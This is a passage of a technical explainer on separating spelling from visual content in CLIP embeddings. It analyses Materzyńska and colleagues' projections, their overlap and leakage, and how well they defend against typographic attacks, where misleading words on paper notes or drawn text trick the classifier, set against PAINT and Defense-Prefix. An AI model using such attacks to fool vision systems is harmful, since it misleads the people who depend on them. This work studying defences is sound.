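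The same reasoning covers a matrix with all 512 rows. If $W$ is square and orthogonal, $W^\top W = I$ holds as well as $WW^\top = I$, so

$$(Wa)\cdot(Wb) = a^\top W^\top W\, b = a \cdot b .$$

Taking $b = a$ shows that lengths stay the same too, so every cosine and every ranking is unchanged. Such a matrix rotates or reflects the whole space, so training can't make it better or worse than CLIP. When Materzyńska and colleagues trained a 512 × 512 matrix, its accuracy was almost the same as CLIP's. The small difference is what one would expect from a penalty that encourages orthogonality without enforcing it exactly. With fewer than 512 rows, $W^\top W$ is the projection onto the subspace rather than the identity, so any improvement over CLIP comes from the directions that $W$ leaves out.

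### Why 64 dimensions for spelling and 256 for vision

To choose the size of the spelling subspace, Materzyńska and colleagues trained matrices with 32, 64, 96 and so on up to 512 dimensions, using only $L_4$ and the penalty. They then measured how often each matrix matched the word image of a nonsense string to the right typed string. Accuracy was highest at 64 dimensions, about 26 percentage points above plain CLIP's, and fell steadily towards both ends of the range. They concluded that 64 dimensions are enough to encode the ability to recognize written text.

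The decline above 64 occurs because the penalty forces every additional direction to count in full. A direction that carries little about the letters and a lot about something else, such as whether the embedding comes from an image or a text, adds more disturbance than signal. A larger subspace can therefore do worse even when it contains the smaller one and all its information.

Below 64 dimensions, the strings are probably too close together to tell apart reliably. Among 20,000 vectors pointing in random directions, the closest to a given vector will have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.17 in 512 dimensions, 0.47 in 64, and 0.63 in 32. The true match has to score higher than this accidental one, which gets harder with fewer dimensions. CLIP's embeddings are not random, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

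The best size, among those tested in steps of 32, is a compromise between the two effects for one task and one loss. It is not the number of directions that contain any spelling, because the other 448 dimensions can still hold traces of the letters that are too weak or too mixed with other content to help in this test.

The visual projection worked best with 256 dimensions on task 1, finding the original photograph for a photograph with a word on it. Photographs differ in shape, colour, texture, setting and much else, so they plausibly need more dimensions than strings of at most ten letters.

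Materzyńska and colleagues trained the two matrices separately instead of defining the visual subspace as what remains after removing the spelling subspace, which is why the two sizes add up to 320, not 512. The penalty makes the rows within each matrix perpendicular to one another, but neither loss compares the two matrices, so the subspaces can overlap even though the researchers describe them as orthogonal. If two subspaces of these sizes were chosen at random, a vector from the spelling subspace would keep on average half of its squared length when projected onto the visual one. The losses should reduce that share considerably, since the visual projection has to ignore added words, but they don't require it to reach zero.

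### A worked example in four dimensions

A variant of the earlier invented example with the apple and the note shows what overlap does to a projection. The four coordinates again stand for apple-look, iPod-look, apple-spelling and iPod-spelling, but now all vectors have length 1 and the typed names lean towards appearance:

| Vector | Apple-look | iPod-look | Apple-spelling | iPod-spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
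| Apple with an "iPod" note | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.866 |
| Typed "apple" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Typed "iPod" | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

The cosine between the picture and "apple" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the cosine with "iPod" is 0.866 × 0.6 = 0.52, so CLIP's answer is "iPod". The visual projection here would be the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows are orthonormal. It turns the picture into (0.5, 0), "apple" into (0.8, 0) and "iPod" into (0, 0.8). The cosines are now 1 and 0, and the answer is "apple".

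This works perfectly because the note moves the picture along the iPod-spelling axis and nowhere else. Suppose instead that the written word also makes the picture look slightly like an iPod to CLIP, as the multimodal neurons suggest it might. The note then acts along the direction (0, 0.3, 0, 0.954), which also has length 1 but tilts about 17 degrees towards the iPod-look axis. The picture becomes

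$$0.5\,(1,0,0,0) + 0.866\,(0,\,0.3,\,0,\,0.954) = (0.5,\ 0.26,\ 0,\ 0.826).$$

Before projection, its cosine with "iPod" rises to 0.70, while its cosine with "apple" stays at 0.40. The matrix $W$ now gives (0.5, 0.26), which has length 0.56. After projection, the cosine with "iPod" is 0.26 / 0.56, or about 0.46, up from 0 before the tilt. The cosine with "apple" is 0.89.

So "apple" still scores highest, but part of the written word remains after the projection. That part is only 0.26 long, in a picture vector of length 1. It has more effect after the projection because the cosine divides by the length of what remains, and the projection has removed most of the vector. Larger letters make this worse. If the fruit contributes only 0.25 and the note 0.968, the projected picture vector is (0.25, 0.29), and the answer is "iPod" again.

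A trained projection can do better than this $W$ by using other directions. If the second row is changed to (0, 0.954, 0, −0.3), which is perpendicular to the tilted direction of the note, the picture with the smaller note becomes (0.5, 0). Its cosine with "iPod" returns to 0, and its cosine with a plain picture of an apple rises from 0.89 to 1. Since $L_1$ rewards a close match between a photograph with a word and the same photograph without it, training would move $W$ towards the new matrix.

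Blocking the word also slightly weakens purely visual signals. The projection shrinks the vector for a plain picture of an iPod, (0, 1, 0, 0), to 0.954 of its length, a loss of about 5% that would grow with a stronger tilt.

With four dimensions and a single note, one row can fit exactly. The real projection has to work for hundreds of thousands of strings on all kinds of photographs. A 256-dimensional subspace probably can't block every string and still contain everything that distinguishes one photograph from another, so the trained projection keeps the directions where words interfere least.

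## How cleanly the two subspaces separate

Materzyńska and colleagues tested the finished projections on the 20,258 English words they had set aside, on the same number of nonsense strings, and on ImageNet photographs with and without these strings drawn on them. In each test, they projected a picture and all the candidates, then checked whether the right candidate was the most similar to the picture. The table shows the percentage of trials in which it was. Guessing would score 0.1% on the first two tasks, which have a thousand classes, and 0.005% on the others.

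| Task | CLIP | Spelling | Spelling, no penalty | Visual | Visual, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to class name | 56.72 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 50.37 | 12.89 |
| Photograph with string to class name | 33.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 40.62 | 9.40 |
| Word image to typed string, real words | 76.27 | 91.89 | 82.07 | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| Word image to typed string, nonsense | 61.88 | 88.15 | 79.86 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
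| Photograph with string to typed string, real words | 62.57 | 90.30 | 76.78 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Photograph with string to typed string, nonsense | 48.52 | 84.77 | 74.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Photograph with string to word image, real words | 98.87 | 99.55 | 98.19 | 9.14 | 0.09 |
| Photograph with string to word image, nonsense | 95.64 | 99.10 | 97.88 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Photograph with string to same photograph without it, real words | 89.97 | 1.21 | 0.60 | 97.84 | 23.48 |
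| Photograph with string to same photograph without it, nonsense | 89.53 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 98.42 | 31.88 |

In the spelling subspace, object-naming accuracy falls from 56.72% to 0.19%, while reading accuracy rises. Images of real words match their typed strings in 91.89% of cases, up from 76.27%, and images of nonsense words do so in 88.15%, up from 61.88%. The 448 dimensions that the projection drops must have been interfering with reading. The gain is larger still when the string is on a photograph, where there is more visual content to interfere.

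The advantage of real words over nonsense shrinks from 14.4 points in CLIP to 3.7 in the spelling subspace. Scores near 100% leave less room for a gap, but the odds of a correct match also move closer together, from 2.0 times as high for real words in CLIP to 1.5 times as high in the subspace. So part of what makes real words easier for CLIP seems to lie outside the directions that best distinguish strings.

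The spelling subspace retains a little information about the photograph. Searching this subspace with a photograph that has a text string on it retrieves the same photograph without the string about 1% of the time, roughly 200 times the rate expected by chance. Some of these matches may come from writing that was already in the photograph, such as a shop sign, because that writing appears in both versions.

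The visual subspace shows roughly the reverse pattern. Accuracy at matching word images to typed strings falls to 1.39% for real words and 0.09% for nonsense. A photograph with an added string fails to match its original in about one case in fifty, compared with one in ten for CLIP. Accuracy on photographs with added strings rises from 33.04% to 40.62%, but on clean photographs it falls from 56.72% to 50.37%.

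Some loss of accuracy on clean photographs was to be expected. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) found that the embeddings of images and captions hardly vary along only 14 of ViT-B/32's 512 directions. Removing those 14 left top-5 accuracy on ImageNet unchanged, while removing 14 others at random lowered it slightly. The visual projection removes 256 dimensions, so it must remove many that carry information. Projecting onto a random 256-dimensional subspace would show how much accuracy is lost just from halving the number of dimensions, but Materzyńska and colleagues don't report this comparison.

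The loss is larger outside ImageNet, which suggests that the visual subspace captures the appearance of ImageNet's objects much better than appearance in general. In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the visual projection on ten collections of clean pictures, and average accuracy fell from 61.59% to 49.50%. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on ImageNet but by 29 points, from 84.13% to 55.01%, on Food101, a collection of food photographs. The training used only ImageNet's photographs and class names, so little in it favored keeping directions that distinguish one dish from another.

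### Training without the orthogonality penalty

Without the penalty, the spelling projection scored 8 to 14 points lower on the tasks with typed strings, though it still did better than CLIP. On IIIT5K, a set of words cropped from photographs, it scored about 20 points lower.

Training without the penalty harms the visual projection far more than the written-word projection. The visual projection classifies only 12.89% of clean photographs correctly, and it matches a photograph with an added string to its original in 23% to 32% of cases instead of 98%. This is likely because strings differ in fewer ways than photographs do, so the few directions that training enlarges without the penalty distinguish strings better than photographs.

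The same projection retains almost no trace of the strings, with every reading score at 0.09% or below. Low leakage alone is poor evidence of separation, because a projection that discarded everything would leak nothing. A better test compares how much of the writing a projection removes with how much of the photograph it keeps.

### What added text still costs

Adding a text string to a photograph still lowers accuracy by 9.75 points in the visual subspace, compared with 23.68 points in CLIP. This 13.93-point difference overstates the improvement, because only 7.58 points of it come from higher accuracy on photographs with strings. The other 6.35 points come from lower accuracy on clean photographs.

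Materzyńska and colleagues trained projections with different numbers of loss terms, and comparing them offers a hint about the remaining drop in accuracy. The next table shows the results as terms are added one at a time. The fourth column gives the share of clean accuracy lost to the string, which is 42% for CLIP. In the last two columns, the first number is for real words and the second is for nonsense.

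| Losses in the visual projection | Clean | With string | Share lost | Photograph with string to word image | Word image to typed string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 41.30 | 34.01 | 18% | 7.78 / 1.46 | 2.11 / 0.08 |
| and $L_6$ | 49.92 | 40.96 | 18% | 13.51 / 2.81 | 5.87 / 0.30 |
| and $L_2$ | 51.52 | 41.39 | 20% | 21.21 / 4.96 | 8.47 / 0.50 |
| and $-L_5$ (final model) | 50.37 | 40.62 | 19% | 9.14 / 1.98 | 1.39 / 0.09 |
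| and $-L_3$ | 49.68 | 40.05 | 19% | 10.67 / 2.80 | 0.08 / 0.00 |
| and $-L_4$ | 49.60 | 40.05 | 19% | 10.45 / 2.78 | 0.07 / 0.01 |

The share lost stays between 18% and 20%, while the match between a photograph with a real word and its word image varies from 7.78% to 21.21%. If CLIP's reading of the particular word caused most of the remaining errors, the two should rise and fall together. Something else probably causes many of these errors, and the obvious candidate is that letters cover part of the object.

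A mirrored word covers as many pixels as a normal one but is much harder to read. Wang and colleagues flipped whole pictures horizontally and tested CLIP on them. On photographed objects with written labels, its accuracy at naming the written word fell from 36.38% to 0.57%. Flipping pictures without added writing barely changed object recognition. On pictures with added writing, object accuracy rose from 37.56% to 55.97% across ten synthetic collections and three photographed ones.

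That average is not directly comparable with the 61.38% for flipped clean pictures, because the photographed collections have no clean version. But if accuracy on the photographed collections was between 60% and 80% after flipping, it must have averaged between 49% and 55% on the synthetic ones. That is roughly 6 to 13 points below the figure for flipped clean pictures. Reading can hardly explain this drop, which is about as large as the drop that remains in the visual subspace.

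But covered pixels probably don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that wrong class names lowered the visual projection's accuracy by 9.5 points, close to the 9.75 that Materzyńska and colleagues had measured with random strings. On the same pictures, the writing lowered accuracy by only 5.9 points for PAINT, a method that fine-tunes CLIP and then mixes the new weights with the old ones. The letters cover the same parts of the objects for both models, so unless fine-tuning made PAINT better at recognizing partly hidden objects, covered pixels can explain at most about 6 of the 9.5 points, and the rest is a remaining effect of the writing.

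### Why real words leak more than nonsense

In the final visual subspace, searching with a photograph that has a string added to it still retrieves the word image of that string in 9.14% of cases for real words and 1.98% for nonsense strings. That is about 1,850 real words and 400 nonsense strings out of 20,258 each, while guessing would get one right in each set.

The low percentages partly reflect the long list of candidates. If the similarities of wrong candidates follow a bell curve, and those of right candidates follow the same curve shifted upwards, the right candidate needs a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations to rank first 9.14% of the time against 20,257 wrong ones. With the same shift and only a hundred candidates, it would rank first about 55% of the time. The figure for nonsense strings would be about 28%.

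The leak is much smaller when pictures are compared with typed text, as in zero-shot classification. The 0.18% for real words corresponds to about 8% among a hundred candidates, compared with 1% by guessing. These estimates are rough, and would be too high if a minority of words survived the projection almost intact and the others disappeared. Still, they show why scores close to zero on a list of 20,000 shouldn't reassure anyone about photographed attacks, where the list of labels is short.

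Meaning may explain the difference between real words and nonsense. A projection that keeps the appearance of playgrounds may also keep the small component that the word image "playground" shares with photographs of them. A dog photograph with "playground" written on it and the word image "playground" would then both keep some of this component, which would make them more similar to each other. "Vfnpcd" names nothing, so it has no such component. If so, part of the leak comes from CLIP having already turned the letters into something like the thing they name, and a projection of the finished embedding can't separate that from content that came from a pictured playground.

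A simpler explanation is that CLIP represents familiar words more distinctly before the projection. Even if the projection weakened all strings equally, more of the familiar ones would remain recognizable.

Adding the loss terms $L_2$ and $L_6$ partly tests whether real words leak more than nonsense because of their meaning. Both terms tie pictures to class names, so adding them should preserve meaning and increase the leak more for real words. The leak rises from 7.78% to 21.21% for real words, a factor of 2.7, and from 1.46% to 4.96% for nonsense, a factor of 3.4. Keeping more of what CLIP needs for class names evidently brings back both real words and nonsense, and this comparison provides no evidence that meaning sets real words apart. Sorting the validation words by how visible their referents are would be a better test. If meaning matters, "drawing" should leak more than "ordinary",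 but Materzyńska and colleagues don't report results for individual words.

### Pictures generated through each projection

Materzyńska and colleagues also used the projections to steer an image generator, VQGAN, to see what each subspace responds to. VQGAN turns a set of discrete codes into a picture. Their program started from random codes and changed them step by step to raise the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of a typed prompt. For each projection, they multiplied both embeddings by $W$ before comparing them. They used 1,000 English words and 1,000 nonsense strings as prompts, all from the validation set.

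With plain CLIP, the prompt "peas" produced an image that looked like peas and also contained letters from the word. The visual projection produced an image that looked like peas but had no letters, while the spelling projection produced legible but imperfect letters.

The researchers ran text-recognition software on the pictures and counted a picture as containing text if the detected word covered more than 10% of its area and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Across all prompts, the spelling projection's detection rate was 25.43 percentage points higher than CLIP's and 54.92 points higher than the visual projection's. The visual projection's rate was close to zero, so CLIP's must have been around 30% and the spelling projection's around 55%.

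The two-letter rule is lenient. Materzyńska and colleagues don't say whether the letters had to be in the right positions. Two random six-letter strings would pass more than a third of the time if position didn't matter, and about 2% of the time if it did. The detection rates therefore indicate how readily each projection produces letters much more than how accurately it reproduces words.

The differences were larger for English words than for nonsense. Plain CLIP already tends to write out a nonsense prompt, presumably because there is nothing else to draw, so the spelling projection adds less.

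With nonsense prompts, the visual projection still produced pictures containing textures that looked like writing, though Materzyńska and colleagues found them closer to Asian scripts than to the Latin alphabet. The projection's near-zero rate leaves out these textures because they can't share two Latin letters with a prompt.

The training losses may explain these textures. Suppose that some direction in CLIP's embedding registers whether a picture contains writing but not what the writing says. In $L_1$, all photographs with a string have about the same component along that direction, which adds about the same amount to their similarity with each plain photograph. This hardly changes the ranking of the candidates or the loss. In $L_5$, both sides of every pair contain writing, so the direction doesn't help to pick out the right pair either. The projection learns to ignore which string is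 present, but the losses do little to make it ignore the presence of writing. This could also explain some of the accuracy drop that added text still causes in the visual subspace, since ImageNet has classes, such as menus and book jackets, that naturally go with writing.

Generation is in one respect a harder test than retrieval, because the program searches for any change that raises the similarity and would add letters if they helped much. The near absence of Latin letters in its output is good evidence that they contribute little to the similarity between a picture and a typed prompt in the visual subspace. But the retrieval tests had already shown that this effect was weak. Written words have a larger effect on the similarity between two pictures, which the generator never compared.

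Without the orthogonality penalty, the spelling projection produced fewer detections, and the visual projection produced the same red pattern for every prompt, again with no letters. The pattern would be the same if a few enlarged directions dominated the comparison and all typed prompts had nearly the same values along them, because the same picture would then match every prompt.

### How much the subspaces overlap

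Materzyńska and colleagues conclude that their method can "cleanly separate" spelling from the visual processing of natural images. But they trained the two matrices separately, so nothing forces the two subspaces to be perpendicular.

One can measure the overlap from the matrices alone. Let $W_s$ be the spelling matrix with 64 orthonormal rows and $W_v$ the visual matrix with 256. The overlap is

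$$o = \frac{1}{64}\,\lVert W_s W_v^\top \rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{m=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_m ,$$

where the norm squared is the sum of all squared entries. The $\theta_m$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, the second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. An overlap of 0 means that the subspaces are perpendicular. An overlap of 1 means that the visual subspace contains the whole spelling subspace.

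Grzywaczewski and colleagues use this measure to compare sets of noise directions in CLIP. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies principal angles to subspaces in a language model and compares them with a thousand pairs of random subspaces. A random baseline is essential because random subspaces of these sizes overlap a lot. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on unsafe content in text-to-image generation, gives the expected overlap of two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space as $k/d$. When the subspaces differ in size, $k$ is the dimension of the larger one, so the expected overlap here is 256/512, or one half.

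The overlap of random pairs would rarely differ from 0.5 by more than 0.01, because it is an average over many directions. The principal angles would range from about 24 to 66 degrees. A measured overlap of 0.4 would therefore be clear evidence that training had moved the subspaces apart, though they would still be far from orthogonal. They could be completely orthogonal, because their 64 and 256 dimensions add up to 320, which is less than the 512 available.

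Materzyńska and colleagues report no value for the overlap between the two subspaces, and their project page repeats the claim of clean separation without giving one. No later measurement seems to have been published. Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that the 2022 work demonstrated separability, but they measure separation between attention heads, not between the two subspaces. The nearest result comes from Wolff and colleagues (2023), in *The Independent Compositional Subspace Hypothesis for the Structure of CLIP's Last Layer*. They found subspaces for colour, size, counting, camera view and pattern that were essentially orthogonal to one another and to the subject of the image. This makes it more plausible that a subspace for written words would also be nearly orthogonal, but they did not test written words.

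Even an overlap close to zero would not show that CLIP separates written words from visual objects completely. The overlap is an average over 64 directions, so if one direction were shared completely and the other 63 were perpendicular, it would be only 1/64, or about 0.016. A visual subspace perpendicular to the spelling subspace could also contain weaker traces of letters that lie outside those 64 dimensions.

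A measure that uses the pictures themselves would catch such traces. *Keep It CALM* calculates what share of an embedding's squared length lies in a given subspace. The same calculation for the shift $\delta = x_{it} - x_i$, which a string causes when someone draws it on a photograph, would be

$$\frac{\lVert W_v\,\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}.$$

A value of 0 for every string would mean that the visual projection blocks added writing completely. Comparing the shifts that different strings cause on the same photograph would separate the effect of the particular letters from the effect of having any writing at all.

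### Failed retrieval and missing information

A low retrieval score means that one particular comparison no longer finds the string, but a different method may still recover it. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes CLIP's zero-shot classifier as a linear readout whose weights come from the text encoder. A linear probe has the same form but learns its weights from examples, so it can give more weight to faint directions that carry the answer and less to strong ones that don't.

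The choice of readout can greatly affect how accurately written words are identified. Wang and colleagues drew wrong class names on ImageNet photographs and compared each picture with phrases such as "text of egg" in unmodified CLIP. This identified the written name in 30.67% of cases. Hufe and colleagues trained probes that identified pasted class names with more than 99% accuracy. They used different CLIP models and 100 classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000, which must explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

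An attribute that one classifier fails to detect may still be recoverable by another. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while preventing a second network, the adversary, from predicting the author's race. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. In their other experiments, new classifiers predicted gender, age and race with 57% to 63% accuracy.

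*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) reports a similar recovery on most of its datasets. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), ordinary logistic regression recovered attributes after adversarial training, though usually less well when the adversarial pressure was stronger.

The comparison with CLIP isn't exact. Elazar and Goldberg's networks could rearrange their whole internal representation to defeat the adversary, whereas the visual projection can only keep or drop directions, which leaves fewer ways to hide information without removing it. However, the projection was trained against a fixed cosine comparison, while Elazar and Goldberg's adversary kept adapting. Some concept-erasure methods are proven to stop any linear classifier from recovering the concept, but this training has no such proof.

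In the loss-term experiments, comparing images with typed text missed information about nonsense strings that comparing images with each other revealed. When Materzyńska and colleagues added $-L_3$ to the visual projection, the match rate between word images of nonsense strings and their typed forms fell to 0.00%, or at most one correct match out of 20,258. In the same subspace, photographs with nonsense strings on them still matched the right word image 2.80% of the time, or in more than 500 cases.

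A direct test would be to train linear probes on the projected embeddings. One could draw a few hundred words on many different photographs, train a probe to name the word from the visual subspace, and test it on new photographs. A second probe could be trained to name objects from the spelling subspace, and both could be compared with probes trained on the full 512 dimensions. Materzyńska and colleagues didn't train such probes, and no later publication appears to report any. A probe for a few hundred words would very probably score far above chance, since cosine similarity, with no training on the projected vectors, still finds one real word in eleven among 20,258.

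## Using the visual subspace against typographic attacks

The visual subspace retains some trace of added words, but it can still be used to defend against typographic attacks as long as that trace doesn't change the predicted class. The defence runs CLIP as usual, then multiplies the image and text embeddings by the visual matrix $W$ before comparing them. For a picture with embedding $x$ and class names with text embeddings $t_c$, the predicted class is the one for which $Wt_c$ has the highest cosine similarity to $Wx$.

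The method changes neither encoder, and users can still add a class by typing its name. But it needs access to the final embeddings, which a service that returns only labels doesn't provide. It also can't be used in systems that bypass the final image embedding, such as the models Liu and colleagues describe, in which the image encoder passes all its patch tokens to a language model.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, object that anyone who has stored image embeddings would have to update them. For classification this isn't necessary. The cosine divides by $\lVert Wx\rVert$, which is the same for every class and so can't change which class wins. The rest of the cosine equals

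$$x \cdot \frac{W^\top W t_c}{\lVert Wt_c\rVert}.$$

One can therefore keep the stored image embeddings as they are and replace each class-name embedding once with the vector on the right. The objection does hold for image search, which ranks many pictures against one phrase, because $\lVert Wx\rVert$ differs from picture to picture. The search engine then has to project its stored embeddings or at least store $\lVert Wx\rVert$ for each picture.

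### Photographs of objects with paper notes

Materzyńska and colleagues photographed 20 objects with eight misleading words on paper notes, 180 pictures in all. CLIP named the object in 49.4% of them, and projecting onto the visual subspace raised this to 77.2%. The projection evidently works on writing in real scenes, even though they had trained it only on photographs with letters added by software.

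If the 180 pictures were independent, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/180}$. This is 3.7 percentage points for CLIP and 3.1 for the visual subspace, which gives 95% intervals of about 42% to 57% and 71% to 83%. The difference of 27.8 points would have a standard error of about 4.9 if the two scores were also independent. Both scores come from the same pictures, so the true error may be smaller, but calculating it requires knowing how many answers the projection changed from right to wrong, which the paper doesn't report.

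But the pictures are not independent, because they show only 20 objects. A mug that CLIP recognizes next to one note is probably easy to recognize next to another. With nine pictures per object and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the standard error of the difference would rise to about 9 points, and the 95% interval would run from 10 to 45 points. In the extreme case where CLIP got either all or none of each object's pictures right, the standard error would be 14.6 points, and the improvement would still be 1.9 times that. The projection very probably helps on such photographs, but this test gives only a rough estimate of how much.

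Publications give different counts of the pictures in the set. The 2022 paper gives 180 in its text and 200 in a figure caption. Azuma and Matsui count 171 pictures in 19 categories. Liu and colleagues repeat those numbers in 2026, although the percentages for their own method fit 160 pictures and not 171. Nine pictures per object would explain both 180 (20 × 9) and 171 (19 × 9), and eight per object, one for each word, would explain 160 (20 × 8). The ninth picture may show the object without a misleading word. If so, 20 of the 180 pictures are not attacks. If CLIP also got all 20 of those right with and without the projection, its accuracy on the other 160 would be 43% without it and 74% with it.

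### Two other sets of photographs

Later papers call this set Disentangling and usually report it together with two others. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, placed notes on objects and took 110 photographs to test PAINT, their method for repairing a weakness in CLIP by fine-tuning. They trained CLIP's image encoder on scene photographs with wrong class names drawn on them, then mixed the new weights with the old:

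$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

The mixing preserves most of CLIP's original abilities. For ViT-L/14, OpenAI's largest vision transformer, accuracy rose by 41 points on the 110 photographs and fell by less than one point on ImageNet.

Azuma and Matsui considered both sets too small, so they made RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs in 100 categories. They took each wrong label from the names of the other objects in the set, for example putting a tag that read "pen" on a frisbee. They chose at random among three styles of lettering, four tag colours and four pen colours, and photographed the objects from distances of 10 centimetres to 2 metres. Liu and colleagues describe RTA-100 as a mixture of synthetic and real pictures drawn partly from existing datasets. This contradicts Azuma and Matsui's account, and Liu and colleagues probably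 confused RTA-100 with the whole collection of tests in that paper.

### An independent comparison

That collection provides the best independent evidence on the visual projection. Azuma and Matsui downloaded the trained matrix for ViT-B/32 and applied it to the output of both encoders. They compared the result with unmodified CLIP, with PAINT and with their own method, Defense-Prefix, which only inserts an artificial word before each typed class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training adjusts only this word's vector, to make CLIP classify pictures correctly despite wrong labels written on them and give nearly the same answers as before on clean pictures.

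Besides the three sets of photographs, the experiments used ten ordinary classification datasets, each in its original form and with wrong class names drawn on the pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | Ten datasets, clean | Ten datasets, wrong names drawn on | Disentangling | PAINT photographs | RTA-100 | Mean of the three photograph sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.55 | 34.59 | 43.27 | 50.00 | 47.20 | 46.82 |
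| Visual projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 77.78 | 55.45 | 57.60 | 63.61 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 53.22 | 58.18 | 53.60 | 55.00 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 71.93 | 63.64 | 58.00 | 64.52 |

On Disentangling, the projection's 77.78% is close to the 77.2% from 2022. CLIP's own score fell from 89 correct pictures out of 180 to 74 out of 171. Leaving out nine pictures can explain at most nine of the 15 lost correct answers, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the phrase around the class names or the list of candidates.

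The projection gains 34.5 points on Disentangling, but only 10.4 on RTA-100 and 5.5 on the PAINT photographs. The PAINT gain is only six pictures, which is within the sampling error. The visual subspace may retain enough detail to tell apart the twenty everyday objects in Disentangling, but too little to do as well on the hundred categories in RTA-100.

The mean of the three sets gives Disentangling's 171 pictures as much weight as RTA-100's 1,000, which favours the projection. If every photograph counts equally, CLIP gets 46.9% right, PAINT 53.9%, the projection 60.1% and Defense-Prefix 60.3%. With this weighting, the projection is still clearly better than PAINT on real notes and about as good as Defense-Prefix.

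The order is different with synthetic text, where PAINT gains 15.3 points over CLIP and the projection only 2.9. Westerhoff and colleagues found that synthetic and photographed attacks lower the accuracy of unprotected models by similar amounts, and concluded that synthetic attacks are a reliable substitute for real ones. Azuma and Matsui's results suggest that this doesn't extend to comparisons between defences. They generated the test labels the same way as PAINT's training labels, with the same fonts, sizes and colours, so PAINT had been trained on this kind of writing. Defense-Prefix had the same advantage but held up much better than PAINT on photographs, so similarity between training and test can't be the whole explanation.

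On the ten datasets, the projection lowers accuracy by 12.05 points on clean pictures and raises it by 2.85 on attacked ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than 81% of the pictures carried a wrong class name. The threshold is 11% for PAINT and 6% for Defense-Prefix. The projection does better on photographs of everyday objects with real notes. Its average gain on the three sets of these photographs, combined with its loss on clean ImageNet pictures, gives a threshold of about 31%, which is still far more than the share of misleading labels in most collections of pictures.

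### What the projection costs on ordinary pictures

The loss averages 12 points but varies widely between datasets. The next table gives accuracy in percent for CLIP and the visual projection, with the clean loss also given as a share of CLIP's score.

| Dataset | Contents | CLIP, clean | Projection, clean | Share lost | CLIP, attacked | Projection, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | varied objects | 88.64 | 80.53 | 9% | 63.97 | 74.73 |
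| ImageNet | varied objects | 62.02 | 54.38 | 12% | 39.10 | 44.91 |
| EuroSAT | satellite pictures | 42.98 | 37.32 | 13% | 4.86 | 16.22 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 87.35 | 75.01 | 14% | 58.95 | 63.61 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 61.74 | 51.06 | 17% | 34.02 | 39.52 |
| DTD | textures | 44.57 | 36.28 | 19% | 25.53 | 33.03 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 66.32 | 51.86 | 22% | 31.32 | 34.95 |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 18.99 | 13.23 | 30% | 10.83 | 8.28 |
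| StanfordCars | car models | 58.72 | 40.33 | 31% | 21.02 | 15.79 |
| Food101 | dishes | 84.14 | 55.01 | 35% | 56.27 | 43.41 |

For aircraft, cars and food, the projection does worse than CLIP even on pictures with a wrong name written on them. On food, it scores 13 points lower than CLIP on these attacked pictures and 29 points lower on clean ones.

The training explains much of this pattern. When CLIP chooses between two classes for a picture $x$, its answer depends on how well $x$ matches the difference between their text embeddings. With $P = W^\top W$ as the orthogonal projection onto the visual subspace, and text embeddings of length 1, this match has two parts:

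$$x\cdot(t_1-t_2) = x\cdot P(t_1-t_2) + x\cdot(I-P)(t_1-t_2).$$

The projection removes the component outside the subspace (it also rescales the text vectors, usually by similar amounts). If the directions that distinguish ramen from pho lie mostly outside the subspace, little remains to tell the two dishes apart. The training losses preserve such directions only if they help sort ImageNet photographs and class names within a batch of 128.

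The projection loses 14% of CLIP's accuracy on pet breeds but around a third on dishes and car models, because ImageNet covers these categories unevenly. About 120 of ImageNet's classes are dogs, so a typical batch contains about 15 dogs, and the projection has to keep directions that distinguish them. Only about twenty classes are prepared foods, so a batch contains two or three pictures of food, and these may be as different as a pizza and an ice cream. The car classes are mostly broad types such as sports cars and minivans, with few individual models such as the Model T.

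Satellite pictures look less like ImageNet than plates of food do, but the share lost on them is only 13%. Their ten classes, such as forest, river and highway, differ in broad ways that even a coarse subspace can preserve. The loss therefore seems to depend most on whether a task requires fine distinctions that ImageNet's classes don't require.

Some of the loss may also arise because the visual projection removes information about writing that helps CLIP recognize objects in clean pictures, such as badges on cars and markings on aircraft. This can't be the main cause, however, because the loss is largest for dishes, which rarely have their names written on them.

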